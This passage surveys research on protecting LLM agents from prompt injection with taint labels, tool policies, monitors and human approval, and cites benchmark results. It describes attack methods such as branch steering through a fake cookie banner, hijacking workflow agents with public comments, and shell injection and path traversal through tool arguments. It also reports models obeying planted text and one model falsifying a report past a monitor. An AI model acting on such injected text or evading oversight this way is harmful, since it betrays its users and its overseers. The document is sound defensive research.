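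OSWorld is a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. Of 109 OSWorld tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without isolation, this version completed 31 at the first attempt and 62 in at least one of five attempts. The reported figure of 57% of performance retained is based on all five attempts, and in practice something would have to identify the successful one. For UI-TARS, a small open model, the success rate on the whole benchmark rose from 24.4% to 29.0% with isolation, but the isolated version had three attempts. Counted in the same way, its first attempts alone would give about 22%.

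An adapted version of Fides completed 20 of 60 tasks at the first attempt and 40 within five attempts, while CaMeL completed 25 and 39. CaMeL used less than twice as many tokens as an unprotected agent. Fides used almost 30 times as many because it sent the full history to the planner at every step.

An attacker cannot add steps to such a program but can influence which branch it follows. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their demonstration, an advertisement imitated a cookie banner. The program contained a routine for dismissing cookie banners, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and opened the attacker's site. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code stopped only some versions of the attack. Having a second model check the first one's answers did not reliably stop it either.

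The researchers had left out the label policies of CaMeL and Fides, so the attack did not defeat those policies. They argue that such policies would be hard to apply here. A check on `send_message(recipient, body)` can use a different rule for each argument, but `click(x, y)` could close a banner, delete a file or place an order, and the coordinates do not show which.

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) proposes a way to endorse some on-screen values without asking the user. The planner specifies the expected value in advance, for example as a value from the user's instruction or a short list of alternatives. A quarantined model reads the value from the screen, and ordinary code checks it against what the planner specified. If it matches, the value becomes trusted and the planner can see it. The page can therefore select one of the planner's alternatives but cannot add its own.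 As with the table lookup in tcpdump, this is safe only if every alternative is acceptable. *SPIDES* (2026) gives browser agents labelled variables that they can inspect, with the same drawback as in Fides.

### Labels in released software

Microsoft added Fides to its Agent Framework in May 2026 as an experimental, opt-in feature, which it announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). When Fides is on, the software hides untrusted results in variables by default and gives the planner a quarantined model without tools. Developers can turn off the hiding and rely on policy checks alone.

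Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a more limited version for GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. This version keeps one label for the whole context, as the basic planner does. It too is experimental, and it enforces policies only for selected tools from GitHub's own server. That server can label its results, but it marks everything from a private repository as trusted, even a stranger's bug report that an employee copied there.

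The Agent Framework has a similar weakness, because it treats the output of any unlabeled tool as trusted and public. If a developer forgets to label an email tool, the agent works normally but treats strangers' emails as trusted. With the opposite default, as in positive tainting, the same oversight would block legitimate calls. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should switch to that default.

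## Keeping labels in the software around the model

An agent's labels depend on ordinary programs as well as on the model. Before the outsider's email reaches the model, one program may decode it and another may insert it into a prompt. After the model requests a tool call, the tool's code may put an argument into a database query or a file path. These programs copy and join strings, so the character-level tracking used in web applications can follow text through them. But the text also moves between programs, into storage and sometimes to another company, and it can lose its label at any step.

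### From a public comment to the prompt

The code-hosting site GitHub lets a project run a workflow, an automatic series of steps, whenever a chosen event occurs. Some workflows now include an agent that sorts bug reports or reviews code. On a public project, a stranger can write a comment that the workflow passes to the agent, and the agent may have credentials that the stranger lacks.

The comment may pass through shell scripts, JavaScript and Python on its way to the model, connected by expressions in the workflow's own configuration language. A tracker inside one program can label the string, but the next program receives only plain text. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes JAW, which carries labels across these boundaries. JAW was built to find workflows whose agents an outsider could hijack, but a defender could use the same kind of tracking.

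JAW first analyses the code to find events that can lead to a call to the agent. It then triggers one of these events in a test, putting a unique code in each text field that an outsider controls. When a program reads text containing one of these codes, JAW records which field the text came from and which range of characters it occupies. JAW lets each string operation run as usual, then updates the ranges. For example, taking a substring shrinks a range, and adding text in front shifts it.

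When a program hands text to the next step, JAW saves the label in a separate record and puts a temporary wrapper containing the record's number around the text. Before the next program uses the text, JAW removes the wrapper and restores the label. Suppose a stranger writes `@bot fix login`. With a made-up notation for the wrapper, the tracking might go like this:

| Step | Text | Characters from the comment |
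|---|---|---|
| A JavaScript program reads the comment | `@bot fix login` | 1–14 |
| It removes the first five characters | `fix login` | 1–9 |
| It hands the text on, and JAW adds a wrapper | `<17>fix login</17>` | 1–9, saved in record 17 |
| A workflow expression adds a heading | `Request: <17>fix login</17>` | unchanged in record 17 |
| JAW removes the wrapper for a Python program | `Request: fix login` | 10–18 |

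The workflow's expressions usually leave the wrapper intact, because they can combine and convert strings but have no general function for removing or replacing part of one. A program outside JAW's control could still damage the wrapper by shortening or re-encoding the text.

JAW treats the request to the model as the sink. It records the complete request, including which characters came from the stranger, whether they are in a system, user or tool message, and any nearby warning that they are untrusted. An agent could use such a record to label part of a message instead of all of it. However, the record covers only the paths that JAW has run. JAW's initial analysis cannot follow code that a workflow downloads or generates as it runs, so it classifies paths that depend on such code as unknown.

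Developers can also look for these flows without running the program. Psalm, a code checker for PHP, reports a *TaintedLlmPrompt* warning when a visitor's input can reach a model's prompt. In the documentation's example, the program passes a question from the URL to the model. The warning would be correct for almost any chatbot, because chatbots are meant to answer visitors' questions. The flow into the prompt is therefore seldom enough reason to block anything, but the label is still needed when the model requests a tool call.

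### From a model's argument to a shell or database

Once the model has written an argument, the tool handles it as an ordinary string. Here is a simple tool that searches a file of notes:

```
1  def search_notes(word):
2      run_shell("grep '" + word + "' notes.txt")
```

If `word` contains a quotation mark, the text after it can become a new shell command. A tracker can prevent this with the same rule as for the login query, because the programmer's fixed text shows where `word` belongs. The rule works regardless of which part of the context led the model to write the argument.

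Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic proposed in 2024. A program called an MCP server offers tools, and the agent's software gives the model each tool's name, description and parameters, but not its code. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) collects 53 reported vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers and classes 81% of them as taint-style, meaning that untrusted input reached a sensitive operation. The sample contains only reported flaws, so it does not show what share of all MCP servers is vulnerable.

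One of the servers, Markdownify, has a tool that fetches a web page and converts it to Markdown. The tool originally checked only that the address was not empty, so an attacker who influenced the model could make the server fetch pages from its own internal network. A developer added code to reject private addresses and anything other than ordinary web links. A user later pointed out that attackers could bypass this check.

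Tool descriptions rarely warn the model of such dangers. Shi and colleagues examined 1,856 tools from 100 servers and found that only 7% of the descriptions mentioned security restrictions or misuse. They propose adding this guidance to the descriptions and having the model reconsider each call before it runs. In a test with 792 malicious prompts, this reduced the attack success rate to 0.13%. The method could help until a server is repaired, but it depends on the model following the guidance, whereas a correct check in the tool's code works regardless of what the model has read.

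### A path in the code and evidence from a run

*TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched for vulnerable tool code on a large scale by treating the model's reply as the taint source. Its checker recognises 97 standard functions that query a model, and uses a language model to identify developers' own versions of them. Without running the code, it traces the reply to any of 236 functions that run commands, open files, query databases or send network requests.

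In 4,772 GitHub projects, the checker found 263 candidate flows. A language model then discarded those where an outsider could not influence the prompt or the code already had an adequate check. The researchers judged 78 of the remaining 114 flows to be real. The paper's figures are not fully consistent. It reports that this filtering lost four real flows, but the number of real flows fell from 95 to 78, and it elsewhere gives a total of 101 paths in 75 projects. The researchers submitted 40 reports to developers, who had confirmed seven by publication. The others were not necessarily wrong, since some developers may not have answered.

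Of the 101 paths, 74 led to functions that run code or commands. Quoting cannot protect a tool built to run model-written code, because the model writes the keywords as well as the data. One such tool, AnyNode, blocked a list of dangerous functions, but the list omitted one that could write files. The researchers recommend allowing only approved operations or running the code in a sandbox, which restricts what the code can do.

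It can also be hard to tell from the code whether a check is adequate. The coding agent gpt-engineer was meant to edit files only inside `/tmp/repo/`, so it checked that every path began with that text. The path `/tmp/repo/../../root/notes.txt` passes this check, but `..` means "go up one folder", so the operating system opens `/root/notes.txt`. The check has to interpret a path as the operating system does, just as an SQL checker has to parse a query as the database does.

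A path in the code shows only that a value could travel from the model's reply to a sensitive operation. It does not show that a model would ever write a harmful value, or that the value would satisfy every condition on the way. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, obtained stronger evidence by running the agents. Their tool, AgentFuzz, found 828 places in 20 popular open-source agents where the code called a sensitive function. It tested each place as follows:

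1. It traces the code backwards from the sensitive call to find the functions that lead to it.
2. A language model infers from the functions' names what they do, and writes a request that should make the agent use them.
3. AgentFuzz runs the agent and records how close it came to the sensitive call.
4. If the agent did not reach the call, AgentFuzz revises the request. It can ask for a different action or change a value to satisfy a condition in the code.
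5. If the agent reaches the call, AgentFuzz puts a harmless test command into the request and checks whether the command arrives at the sensitive function.

In one agent, a search tool ran part of its argument as code, but only if the argument contained `source_doc`. To add `source_doc` in the right place, AgentFuzz had to identify which words of the request had become the argument. It looks for the longest string that appears in both. This works because AgentFuzz writes the request and can include text for the model to copy, but it would be unreliable if the model reworded the text.

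AgentFuzz reported 34 vulnerabilities in 14 agents, and the researchers confirmed that all 34 were exploitable. On the same agents, LLMSmith, an earlier tool that reports paths it finds in the code, identified 10 real vulnerabilities and raised 332 false alarms. The researchers also checked 83 of the places that AgentFuzz had not flagged. In 78 of them, users could not influence the sensitive call, and in another four, strict checks protected it. The remaining one was a real vulnerability.

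A tool that tests agents by running them needs a working copy of each one, which limits how many it can test. When He and colleagues tried their own checker and AgentFuzz on 35 known vulnerabilities, the checker found 27 and AgentFuzz found seven, partly because AgentFuzz could not set up and run many of the programs. A test that fails to reach a sensitive call is also weak evidence that the call is safe, especially since AgentFuzz spent at most five minutes on each call.

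A successful AgentFuzz run does not show that prompt injection would work, because AgentFuzz assumes that the attacker gives the agent its request directly. An outsider who can only send an email must also get the agent to read it and the model to put the harmful text into an argument. A run that starts with the email could show that both steps happen, but only for that email and that model. During normal use, software can instead combine a label from the email with the tracking inside the tool, but it still needs a rule, such as conservative labelling, to decide whether the output of the model call between them gets the label.

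### Notes that outlive a session

AgentFuzz missed the remaining flaw because the attack took two steps. The agent, Devika, stored text from one request and passed it to a sensitive function only during a second interaction. TaintDroid kept a tag for each file, which preserved the label after an app closed. An agent that keeps notes between conversations needs a similar way to preserve their labels.

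In a test case from Cai and colleagues, an agent reads a confidential revenue forecast and stores it in Mem0, a memory system for agents. Three days later, in a new session, the user asks for an operations report. The agent retrieves the note and includes the forecast. A tracker that kept labels only while the agent was running would have lost the forecast's label at the end of the first session. NeuroTaint, the researchers' auditor, preserves it in these steps:

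1. When the agent stores the note, NeuroTaint saves the note's labels with it under the key `_nt_taint`.
2. At the end of the session, NeuroTaint saves its full list of labels and its graph of earlier steps to disk.
3. It reloads them when the next session begins.
4. When the agent retrieves the note, NeuroTaint restores the labels stored with it.
5. When the agent writes the report, NeuroTaint checks whether the forecast influenced it.

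Retrieving the note does not raise an alarm, because the agent might not use it. The saved label only ensures that the forecast is among the sources NeuroTaint considers when it examines the report.

Labeling each note separately keeps one outsider's email from tainting the whole memory, but only while the notes stay separate. A memory system may use a language model to rewrite or merge the notes.

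Suppose one note records the user's statement that the manager prefers short summaries, and another records the outsider's false claim that the manager has a new email address. If the memory system merges them, the new note needs the join of both labels, which makes the user's preference untrusted along with the address. If the system instead saves the merged note without the labels, the false address appears trusted, and the agent may send the next summary there. The system could avoid both problems by keeping the original notes and using the merged version only to find them.

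Deleting notes can also lose the label. If the outsider's claim leads the memory system to delete the manager's real address as out of date, no note remains to carry the label. As in Fenton's program, the influence comes through something that is missing. To record it, the system would need to keep a labelled entry for the deletion.

Saving the labels does not make it easier to estimate what the model did with the text. In Cai and colleagues' benchmark of 20 agent frameworks, NeuroTaint had its lowest detection rate on Mem0, where it found seven of ten flows. Delayed retrieval, like repeated rewording, can leave too little resemblance for NeuroTaint to detect. Conservative labelling would avoid such misses by adding the label of every retrieved note to the context.

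### Two safe tool calls that leak a key

When a tool returns text without a label, the agent's software can use the union rule that TaintDroid used for native methods, which gives the output every label found on the inputs. This covers a translation service that returns a translated email, for example. But if one tool saves the email in a shared document and another reads it back a week later, the second tool's arguments may contain nothing from the email. Unless the document has kept the label, the software has to assume its contents are untrusted.

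A more precise rule requires knowing what the tool does, and its description may be wrong or incomplete. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, give the example of a tool that says it writes text to a file but also reports the length of the text to an outside server. The researchers, who work at Brown University, propose that an automatic analysis of the tool's code should produce a summary of its effects, which they call a synopsis. For this tool, the synopsis would be:

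| Input | Effect |
|---|---|
| File path | writes to the file system |
| Text | writes to the file system |
| Text | sends data over the network |

When the agent's software connects to the tool server, it receives the synopsis, which it compares with the user's policy before each call. The server may belong to another company, so the software also needs evidence that the server is running the analysed code. Adam and colleagues suggest remote attestation, in which security hardware certifies which program a remote computer is running.

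The synopsis cannot specify which file the tool will write to, because the path is supplied only when the tool is called. The tool's developer therefore places a small sandbox around each sensitive operation. The agent's software sends rules for the sandbox, such as "write only in this folder", with every call. The code analysis checks that the tool cannot bypass or change these rules.

Separate rules for each call are useful when two calls are harmless alone but dangerous together. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks an agent to copy a `.env` settings file into a project, and later asks it to publish the project on GitHub. If the file contains a secret key, publishing it reveals the key. Claude 4.5 Haiku made this mistake in a test. In the proposed system, the rules for the second call can either block network access altogether or hide the `.env` file so the rest of the project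 can still be published.

Adam and colleagues tested their prototype on three situations, each with a harmless and a harmful version. It allowed all three harmless versions and blocked all three harmful ones. A single fixed sandbox for the whole server blocked only one of the harmful versions, and also blocked a change that the user had requested. The code analysis alone blocked all three harmful versions but also one of the harmless ones. The six replayed cases illustrate the design but are too few to estimate how often it would fail.

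The experiment also assumed that a correct policy was available before each call. In the publishing example, the correct policy depends on whether the copied file contains a secret, which the sandbox cannot determine by itself. A label on the original key could supply this information if the copying tool preserved the label, as TaintDroid's file tags were meant to do. The sandbox could then enforce the restriction.

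The prototype controls web access by domain, so it may not be able to distinguish reading a post from publishing one if both use the same domain. The analysis also cannot inspect the internals of external databases, shell commands or web services, so it has to assume they have broad effects. If the software detects a violation late in a series of calls, earlier changes may already have taken effect. The researchers suggest treating the calls as one transaction, so that either all the changes take effect or none do.

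### Labels from another company's agent

Suppose the manager also has an agent, run by a different company, and the user's agent sends it the summary. The label "trusted" would be of little use on its own to the manager's agent, because the two companies may trust different people. A list of everyone who may have influenced the summary would be more informative, provided both companies can identify the people on it.

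The manager's agent also has to decide whether to trust the label. It can accept an added writer or a removed reader from anyone, because these changes only make the label more restrictive, although a false restriction might block useful work. An attacker could falsely claim that the text is free of outside influence, so the agent would have to verify the sender and decide whether the sender's tracking is reliable before accepting that claim.

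To keep data confidential, the sender has to trust the recipient. The user's agent can check that the manager is allowed to read the summary before sending it, but it cannot stop the other company's software from ignoring the label afterwards. Remote attestation could provide evidence about that software if the other company agreed to use it.

Another approach examines the text itself as it passes between agents. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) lists one such system, Token-Flow Firewall, which checks the text's meaning. Such a check might find suspicious content that arrives without a label, but it cannot reliably identify who wrote an ordinary sentence.

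Adam and colleagues raise this problem for instructions that an agent stores or receives through someone else. If a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in their email, the software needs a record of whose authority lies behind each task. They suggest that tools could attach this information when the agent retrieves an email or writes to its memory, and restore it later. Without it, a stored note such as "send the report on Friday" would look the same whether the user or an outsider had written it.

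## Deciding which tool-call arguments may be untrusted

To decide whether a call should go ahead, a system needs both correct labels and a rule for each tool that specifies which labels it accepts. Someone has to write these rules, and a rule that suits the recipient of a message may be wrong for its body.

### Three rules for sending a message

Suppose the software has correct integrity labels for the decision to call `send_message`, for the recipient and for the body. It also has a list of the people who may read everything in the body. It could then apply any of these rules:

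- Strict rule: the decision, the recipient and the body must all be trusted.
- Recipient rule: the decision and the recipient must be trusted, but the body may be untrusted.
- Reader rule: everyone who receives the message must be on the body's list of permitted readers.

The table applies them to the honest and attacked versions of the email example, and to two further calls.

| Call | Strict rule | Recipient rule | Reader rule |
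|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sends the summary to the manager, as the user asked | blocks | allows | allows |
| The outsider's email makes the agent send the user's correspondence to an outside address | blocks | blocks | blocks |
| The outsider's email makes the agent send the manager an extra message | blocks | blocks | allows |
| The agent sends a teammate a report that contains secrets | allows | allows | blocks |

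The strict rule blocks the honest summary because the summary contains the outsider's words. The reader rule allows it because the manager has permission to read all three emails, and blocks the attack because the outsider doesn't have permission to read the colleagues' emails. But the reader rule would let the outsider make the agent send the manager a demand for an urgent payment, as long as the manager had permission to read everything in the message.

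The last row is based on an example in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026). A user asks an agent to debug an application and email a report to a teammate, and sensitive data ends up in the report although every call matches the user's request. The integrity rules don't block these calls because no outsider influenced anything.

Applying the recipient rule and the reader rule together gives the right result in all four rows, but it would also stop a user from deliberately forwarding a colleague's email to a lawyer. In their AgentDojo experiments, Costa and colleagues therefore used a looser policy for sending email. An email could be sent if the decision to send it was trusted, or if it satisfied the reader rule and contained no untrusted link. They reasoned that a disclosure decided in a trusted context is probably intentional. This policy would allow both the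 extra message to the manager and the teammate's report. They required both conditions only for adding people to an existing calendar event. For payments, password changes and deletions, they required only a trusted decision.

None of these policies checked the integrity labels of individual arguments, although the framework allows this. They would therefore still let an email's author decide where a report is sent if the planner passed the address in a variable.

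### Arguments that direct a call

Some arguments determine what a tool call affects, and others only supply content. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) calls an argument authority-bearing if changing it can change who receives something, which resource the call reaches or whose authority it uses. Examples include an email's recipient and attachment, a meeting's participants and a file's path. A subject line, an event description and the text of a file are content.

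IntentFlow sits between the planner and the tools. It compares each authority-bearing argument with a list of what the user authorised and checks where the value came from. It allows content arguments, such as the body of a file or the subject of an email, to come from outside documents. In a test with 200 attacks, IntentFlow stopped all 134 on authority-bearing arguments and all 34 on database queries, but let through 24 of the 32 on content. The overall attack success rate of 12% therefore depends mainly on how many content attacks the benchmark includes.

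The benchmark supplied the list of authorised values and identified the documents that contained attacks. The researchers also assigned a role to every argument by hand. When they instead inferred the roles of 150 arguments in third-party tools, they missed 25.9% of the authority-bearing ones. The weaker rule for content would then apply to each missed argument, such as a recipient.

### An invoice, a file of instructions and two kinds of false text

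Suppose a supplier emails an invoice and the user asks the agent to pay it. The account number has to come from the invoice, which is untrusted. A rule that requires a trusted account number blocks the payment, whether the invoice is genuine or forged. A rule that checks only whether the decision to pay is trusted allows the payment in both cases. The taint label on the account number is correct either way, but it doesn't show whether the account belongs to the supplier, which is what the user needs to know.

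Strict policy checks can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, CaMeL completes half as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks with its checks as without them. The same paper describes an agent, Randori, that always enforces its label rules. Randori completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without checks, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. An agent can therefore enforce labels without losing as many tasks as CaMeL does.

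When the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a file, an outsider's text is supposed to determine the tool calls. Several of AgentDojo's banking tasks work this way, including one that schedules a payment and one that updates the user's details. Fides blocked them, and Costa and colleagues count these failures as intended behaviour. The strict rule and the recipient rule would also block them, because the decision to make each call depends on the file. The reader rule would not help with a payment, because a payment can do harm without revealing a secret.

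A summary can also be false because one of the emails contains a lie. The recipient rule and the reader rule both allow such a summary. The strict rule would block it and every accurate summary of the same emails. Software can warn the manager that an outsider influenced the text, but it would have to attach the same warning to an accurate summary.

False data can also affect more than the body of a message. To measure this, Kim and colleagues adapted AgentDojo. They replaced some travel tasks that relied on ratings, which are hard to manipulate, with tasks that relied on user reviews, and added attacks that planted false information or phishing links. The table shows the share of tasks in which each kind of attack succeeded against an ordinary agent.

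| Model | Planted instructions | Planted data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 45% |
| GPT-4o mini | 44% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12% | 38% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34% | 34% |

All four models date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. But Claude's results show that a model can resist most planted instructions and still act on planted data three times as often as it follows those instructions. An integrity label does not depend on whether the planted text is an instruction or data. If an email falsely claims that the manager has a new address, the address is untrusted whether the email orders the agent to use it or merely mentions it. The recipient rule blocks the call in both cases, and allows false data only in the message body.

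### Trusted values that are wrong

Some harmful calls contain nothing untrusted. In an example from Ameur and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send a summary to "my manager", and the planner picks the legal team's address from the company directory. The directory is a trusted source, so an integrity check accepts the address. The wrong address may result from an outdated entry, a mistake by the model, or an insider who planted a document that everyone in the company trusts.

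The researchers tested 50 calls of this type, each with a wrong recipient, file, participant or web address taken from trusted material. Checking only each value's source let all 50 through. IntentFlow stopped all 50 because the values did not match what the user had authorised, and it allowed all 50 legitimate calls in the same test. A simpler check, which required each value to appear word for word in the user's request, also stopped all the wrong calls, but it rejected 16 of the 50 legitimate ones because the user had referred to a person or web service by another name.

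IntentFlow recognises such names using a directory that the researchers compiled by hand. In a test of 30 legitimate requests involving web addresses, many of which it could not resolve, it allowed only 14. Asking the user about the unresolved cases raised this to 28, assuming the user always answered correctly. The comparison with the request also has a loophole, because any fragment of the request counts as authorised. If the user writes `manager@company.com`, then `ager@company.com` passes too.

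Integrity labels cannot detect a wrong value from a trusted source, a request the model has misunderstood, or a necessary call the agent never makes. They also cannot distinguish a true statement from a false one by the same untrusted author. Detecting these problems requires a record of what the user wanted or a separate source of facts.

### Ways to endorse a value

A rule that blocks the invoice needs an exception for genuine invoices. The software can make one by endorsing the account number, provided the evidence for doing so addresses the specific threat. A format check can show that the number has the right length and valid check digits, but a fraudster's account number would pass too. The check would help against someone trying to smuggle a command into the field, much as a web sanitiser protects one particular sink.

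An allow-list gives better evidence. If the account number must match one the user has paid before, the invoice can only select an existing payee. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* describes several such checks for values an agent finds on a screen. The planner can supply the value it expects from its own knowledge, or have the software compare the value with an approved source. For a message from someone the user trusts, the planner first looks up that person in the user's contacts, and the software then reveals only that sender's message. All of these methods fail for a supplier the user has never paid, and an outdated allow-list can block a supplier who has really changed banks.

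Costa and colleagues note that mail servers can verify a sender's address, so an agent can trust that field even when it can't trust the body. In one AgentDojo task, the agent must find a link to reset a password, and the mailbox contains one message from the service's own domain and another from an AOL address. Fides sometimes returned the wrong link because it labeled both senders alike. A rule that accepted reset links only from the service's domain would exclude the AOL message's link, but it would fail if an attacker took over an account at the service.

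An answer limited to a few types or options can also be safe enough to endorse, if every possible answer leads to an acceptable action. Costa and colleagues mention a more questionable option, which is to label a document trusted after a classifier finds no injection in it, but they warn that this kind of relaxation can weaken the guarantee. Everything that depends on that label is only as reliable as the classifier.

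*The LLMbda Calculus* makes endorsement an explicit operation in the agent's program, so a reviewer can find every place it occurs. The paper also proves that endorsing a value's integrity preserves the program's confidentiality guarantee. For example, a user who confirms that an account number is genuine does not give anyone permission to read the invoice.

When no automatic check is adequate, the software can ask the user. In Kim and colleagues' system, the user can choose to trust a value once, always or never. "Always" also applies to later data with the same recorded attributes, such as source and owner, so one hasty approval may lead the system to trust text that the user has never seen.

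Refusing a call can also leak information. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) points out that a refusal can reveal, for example, that a protected file exists, and the agent may then pass this on in a later message.

### Counting the approvals

A policy that asks the user about every doubtful call may block nothing and still be impractical. Kolluri and colleagues therefore measure autonomy, meaning how much an agent can do safely without asking. For a run τ, let v(τ) be the number of tool calls that do not satisfy the policy and so need approval. They define two measures:

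approval load = sum of v(τ) over all successfully completed tasks

TCR@k = share of tasks completed with v(τ) ≤ k

An agent's task completion rate (TCR) is the share of tasks it completes. TCR@0 allows no approvals, and TCR@∞ allows as many as the agent needs. Kolluri and colleagues criticise uneven comparisons that measure protected agents by TCR@0 and unprotected ones by TCR@∞.

The approval load can mislead on its own because it leaves out failed runs, so an agent that fails the difficult tasks may appear to need few approvals. The approval load also counts endorsing a long email as one approval, the same as confirming a single call.

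For AgentDojo, Kolluri and colleagues used the tool policies of Costa and colleagues and averaged five runs without attacks. The ordinary agent asked for approval before every consequential call, while the others asked only when a call violated the policy. These are the results for the oldest and newest models in the study:

| Agent | GPT-4o: TCR@0 | GPT-4o: TCR@∞ | GPT-4o: load | GPT-5: TCR@0 | GPT-5: TCR@∞ | GPT-5: load |
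|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 28.0% | 72.2% | 59.4 | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 38.4% | 72.2% | 39.4 | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| Fides | 50.3% | 56.3% | 7.8 | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 42.5% | 61.4% | 23.8 | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

With GPT-5, Prudentia completed as many tasks without any approvals as the ordinary agent did with unlimited approvals. With GPT-4o, it completed fewer tasks without approvals than Fides and needed more approvals overall. Prudentia relies on the model to plan around the policies, and GPT-4o apparently did this badly. The planning is also expensive. With GPT-4o, an average banking task cost about 3.9 cents with Prudentia, 1.5 cents with Fides and 0.4 cents with labels alone.

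Kolluri and colleagues also used WASP, a benchmark in which an agent browses simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. It pairs 21 attacks with two user tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post. Each attack appears either as instructions in the page's text or as a link with the attacker's goal in its address, making 84 cases. They labelled everything written by other users as untrusted and the sites' own buttons and fields as trusted. The agent could click or type only if its decision was trusted. Depending on the site and model, planted text diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, and that agent needed an average of 1.0 to 3.7 approvals per task. Prudentia was never diverted, needed no approvals, and completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent with every model. These results cover only tasks whose steps do not depend on what other users have written. An agent that had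 to act on the contents of a bug report would still need an endorsement or an approval.

### Prompts, monitors, approval and taint labels compared

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compares several kinds of defence on the same 13 tasks with 12 tools. Some defences try to influence the model by warning it in the prompt, marking untrusted text or running a detector. Others are monitors, programs that check each call against fixed rules. The strictest is a task-bound monitor, which permits only the actions the user's task needs and stops confidential data from leaving.

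The researchers tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, in 156 attacked and 78 ordinary runs for each defence. The table shows how often the agent carried out the attacker's goal and how often it completed an ordinary task.

| Defence | Attacks carried out, 1.5B | Attacks carried out, 7B | Tasks completed, 1.5B | Tasks completed, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% | 50% | 99% |
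| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 55% | 59% | 100% |
| Warning and marked text | 42% | 40% | 54% | 100% |
| Marked text and detector | 10% | 0% | 37% | 100% |
| List of allowed tools | 42% | 67% | 78% | 99% |
| Thorough argument checks | 9% | 22% | 68% | 95% |
| Task-bound monitor | 1% | 8% | 71% | 99% |
| Task-bound monitor, marked text and detector | 0% | 0% | 44% | 100% |

With the task-bound monitor in place, the smaller model still proposed the attacker's call in 64% of its 156 attacked runs, and the larger model did so in 84% of its 156. The monitor let the attack through in two of the smaller model's runs (1.3%) and 12 of the larger model's (7.7%). All 14 came from one task, in which the user asked for a report on a pressure reading and the attacker wanted the report to be false. Each model ran that task 12 times under attack, so the larger model falsified the report every time. The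 agent was allowed to write the report, and checking the tool or file name could not reveal that its content was wrong.

The monitor's figures are low partly because the researchers judged the attacks using the monitor's own list of permitted actions. The detector did better than the monitor with the larger model, but the attacks were fixed in advance, and nobody tried to design one that would evade the detector. The monitor also helped the smaller model with ordinary tasks by blocking the model's mistakes. Without a monitor, that model made unauthorised calls in 40% of ordinary runs.

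The study tested human approval and taint tracking only in simulation, with made-up reviewers and an assumed rate of tracking errors. The simulated model obeyed every planted instruction and tried every available attack. Each action had a severity from 0 to 10, and the harm of a run was the severity of its worst action.

| Simulated defence | Successful attacks | Average harm | Approvals per ordinary task |
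|---|---|---|---|
| Task-bound monitor | 23% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Monitor, with approval for severe actions | 23% | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Monitor, with approval for severe actions and for moderate ones after untrusted input | 9% | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Both kinds of approval, without a monitor | 100% | 10.00 | 0.60 |

Requiring approval for severe actions stopped no further attacks, since the monitor had already blocked every attack that would have triggered it. Writing a file had a severity of only 3, too low to require approval, so the false report never reached the reviewer. With the taint label, such actions also required approval once the agent had read untrusted text, which reduced average harm by 62%. However, approval requests rose from 0.31 to 0.57 per ordinary task, and completion was 0.8% lower than with the monitor alone. Aljumaily and colleagues could then drop most of the approvals based on severity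 alone, which cut requests to 0.38 per task with no increase in harm.

These numbers come from a simulation in which only 40% of ordinary runs read any untrusted text and one label covers the whole session, as in the basic planner. An email assistant reads strangers' messages in almost every session, so the same rule would interrupt its user far more often. Separate labels for each argument could avoid some of these interruptions, but the summary would still need review if the rule covered the body.

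If the tracker lost every label, average harm rose back to 0.69, the same as with the monitor alone. A weaker monitor left less protection in that case. Severe actions occurred in 1.7% of runs if the reviewer still saw all severe calls, but in 7.7% if the designers had relied on taint labels to reduce the reviewer's workload.

### Approval fatigue and blocked tasks

In Kolluri and colleagues' tests with GPT-5, allowing unlimited approvals let the ordinary labelled agent complete about 28 more of the 97 tasks, with about 40 approval requests. Prudentia completed about seven more tasks, with about seven requests. Refusing all approvals would therefore reduce the number of tasks completed much more for the ordinary agent than for Prudentia. A planner that avoids unnecessary violations also sends the user fewer requests, which leaves more time to review each one.

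Neither Kolluri and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues measured how carefully people read such requests. Aljumaily and colleagues represent fatigue with an assumed formula for the probability that a reviewer catches a bad call:

h = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93ᵏ

L is the average number of approvals per ordinary task, and k is the number of earlier attack attempts and earlier requests in the same run. When L is 0.57, the reviewer catches about 75% of bad calls at first, but only 36% once k reaches 10. The exact numbers are guesses, but repetition is a problem even for a reviewer who never tires. If that reviewer catches 90% of bad requests, the chance of approving at least one of 25 bad requests is 93%.

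The software can limit this by automatically refusing further requests after a fixed number in one run. In the simulation without a monitor, a limit of one reduced the share of runs with a severe action from 100% to 17%, but also reduced ordinary completion from 99.5% to 95.4%. With the monitor, the same limit lowered completion by only about half a percentage point. The simulated tasks were short, with one to three planned calls each. A user with ten jobs on a to-do list would reach a limit of two at the third job, unless they had endorsed the whole list at the start.
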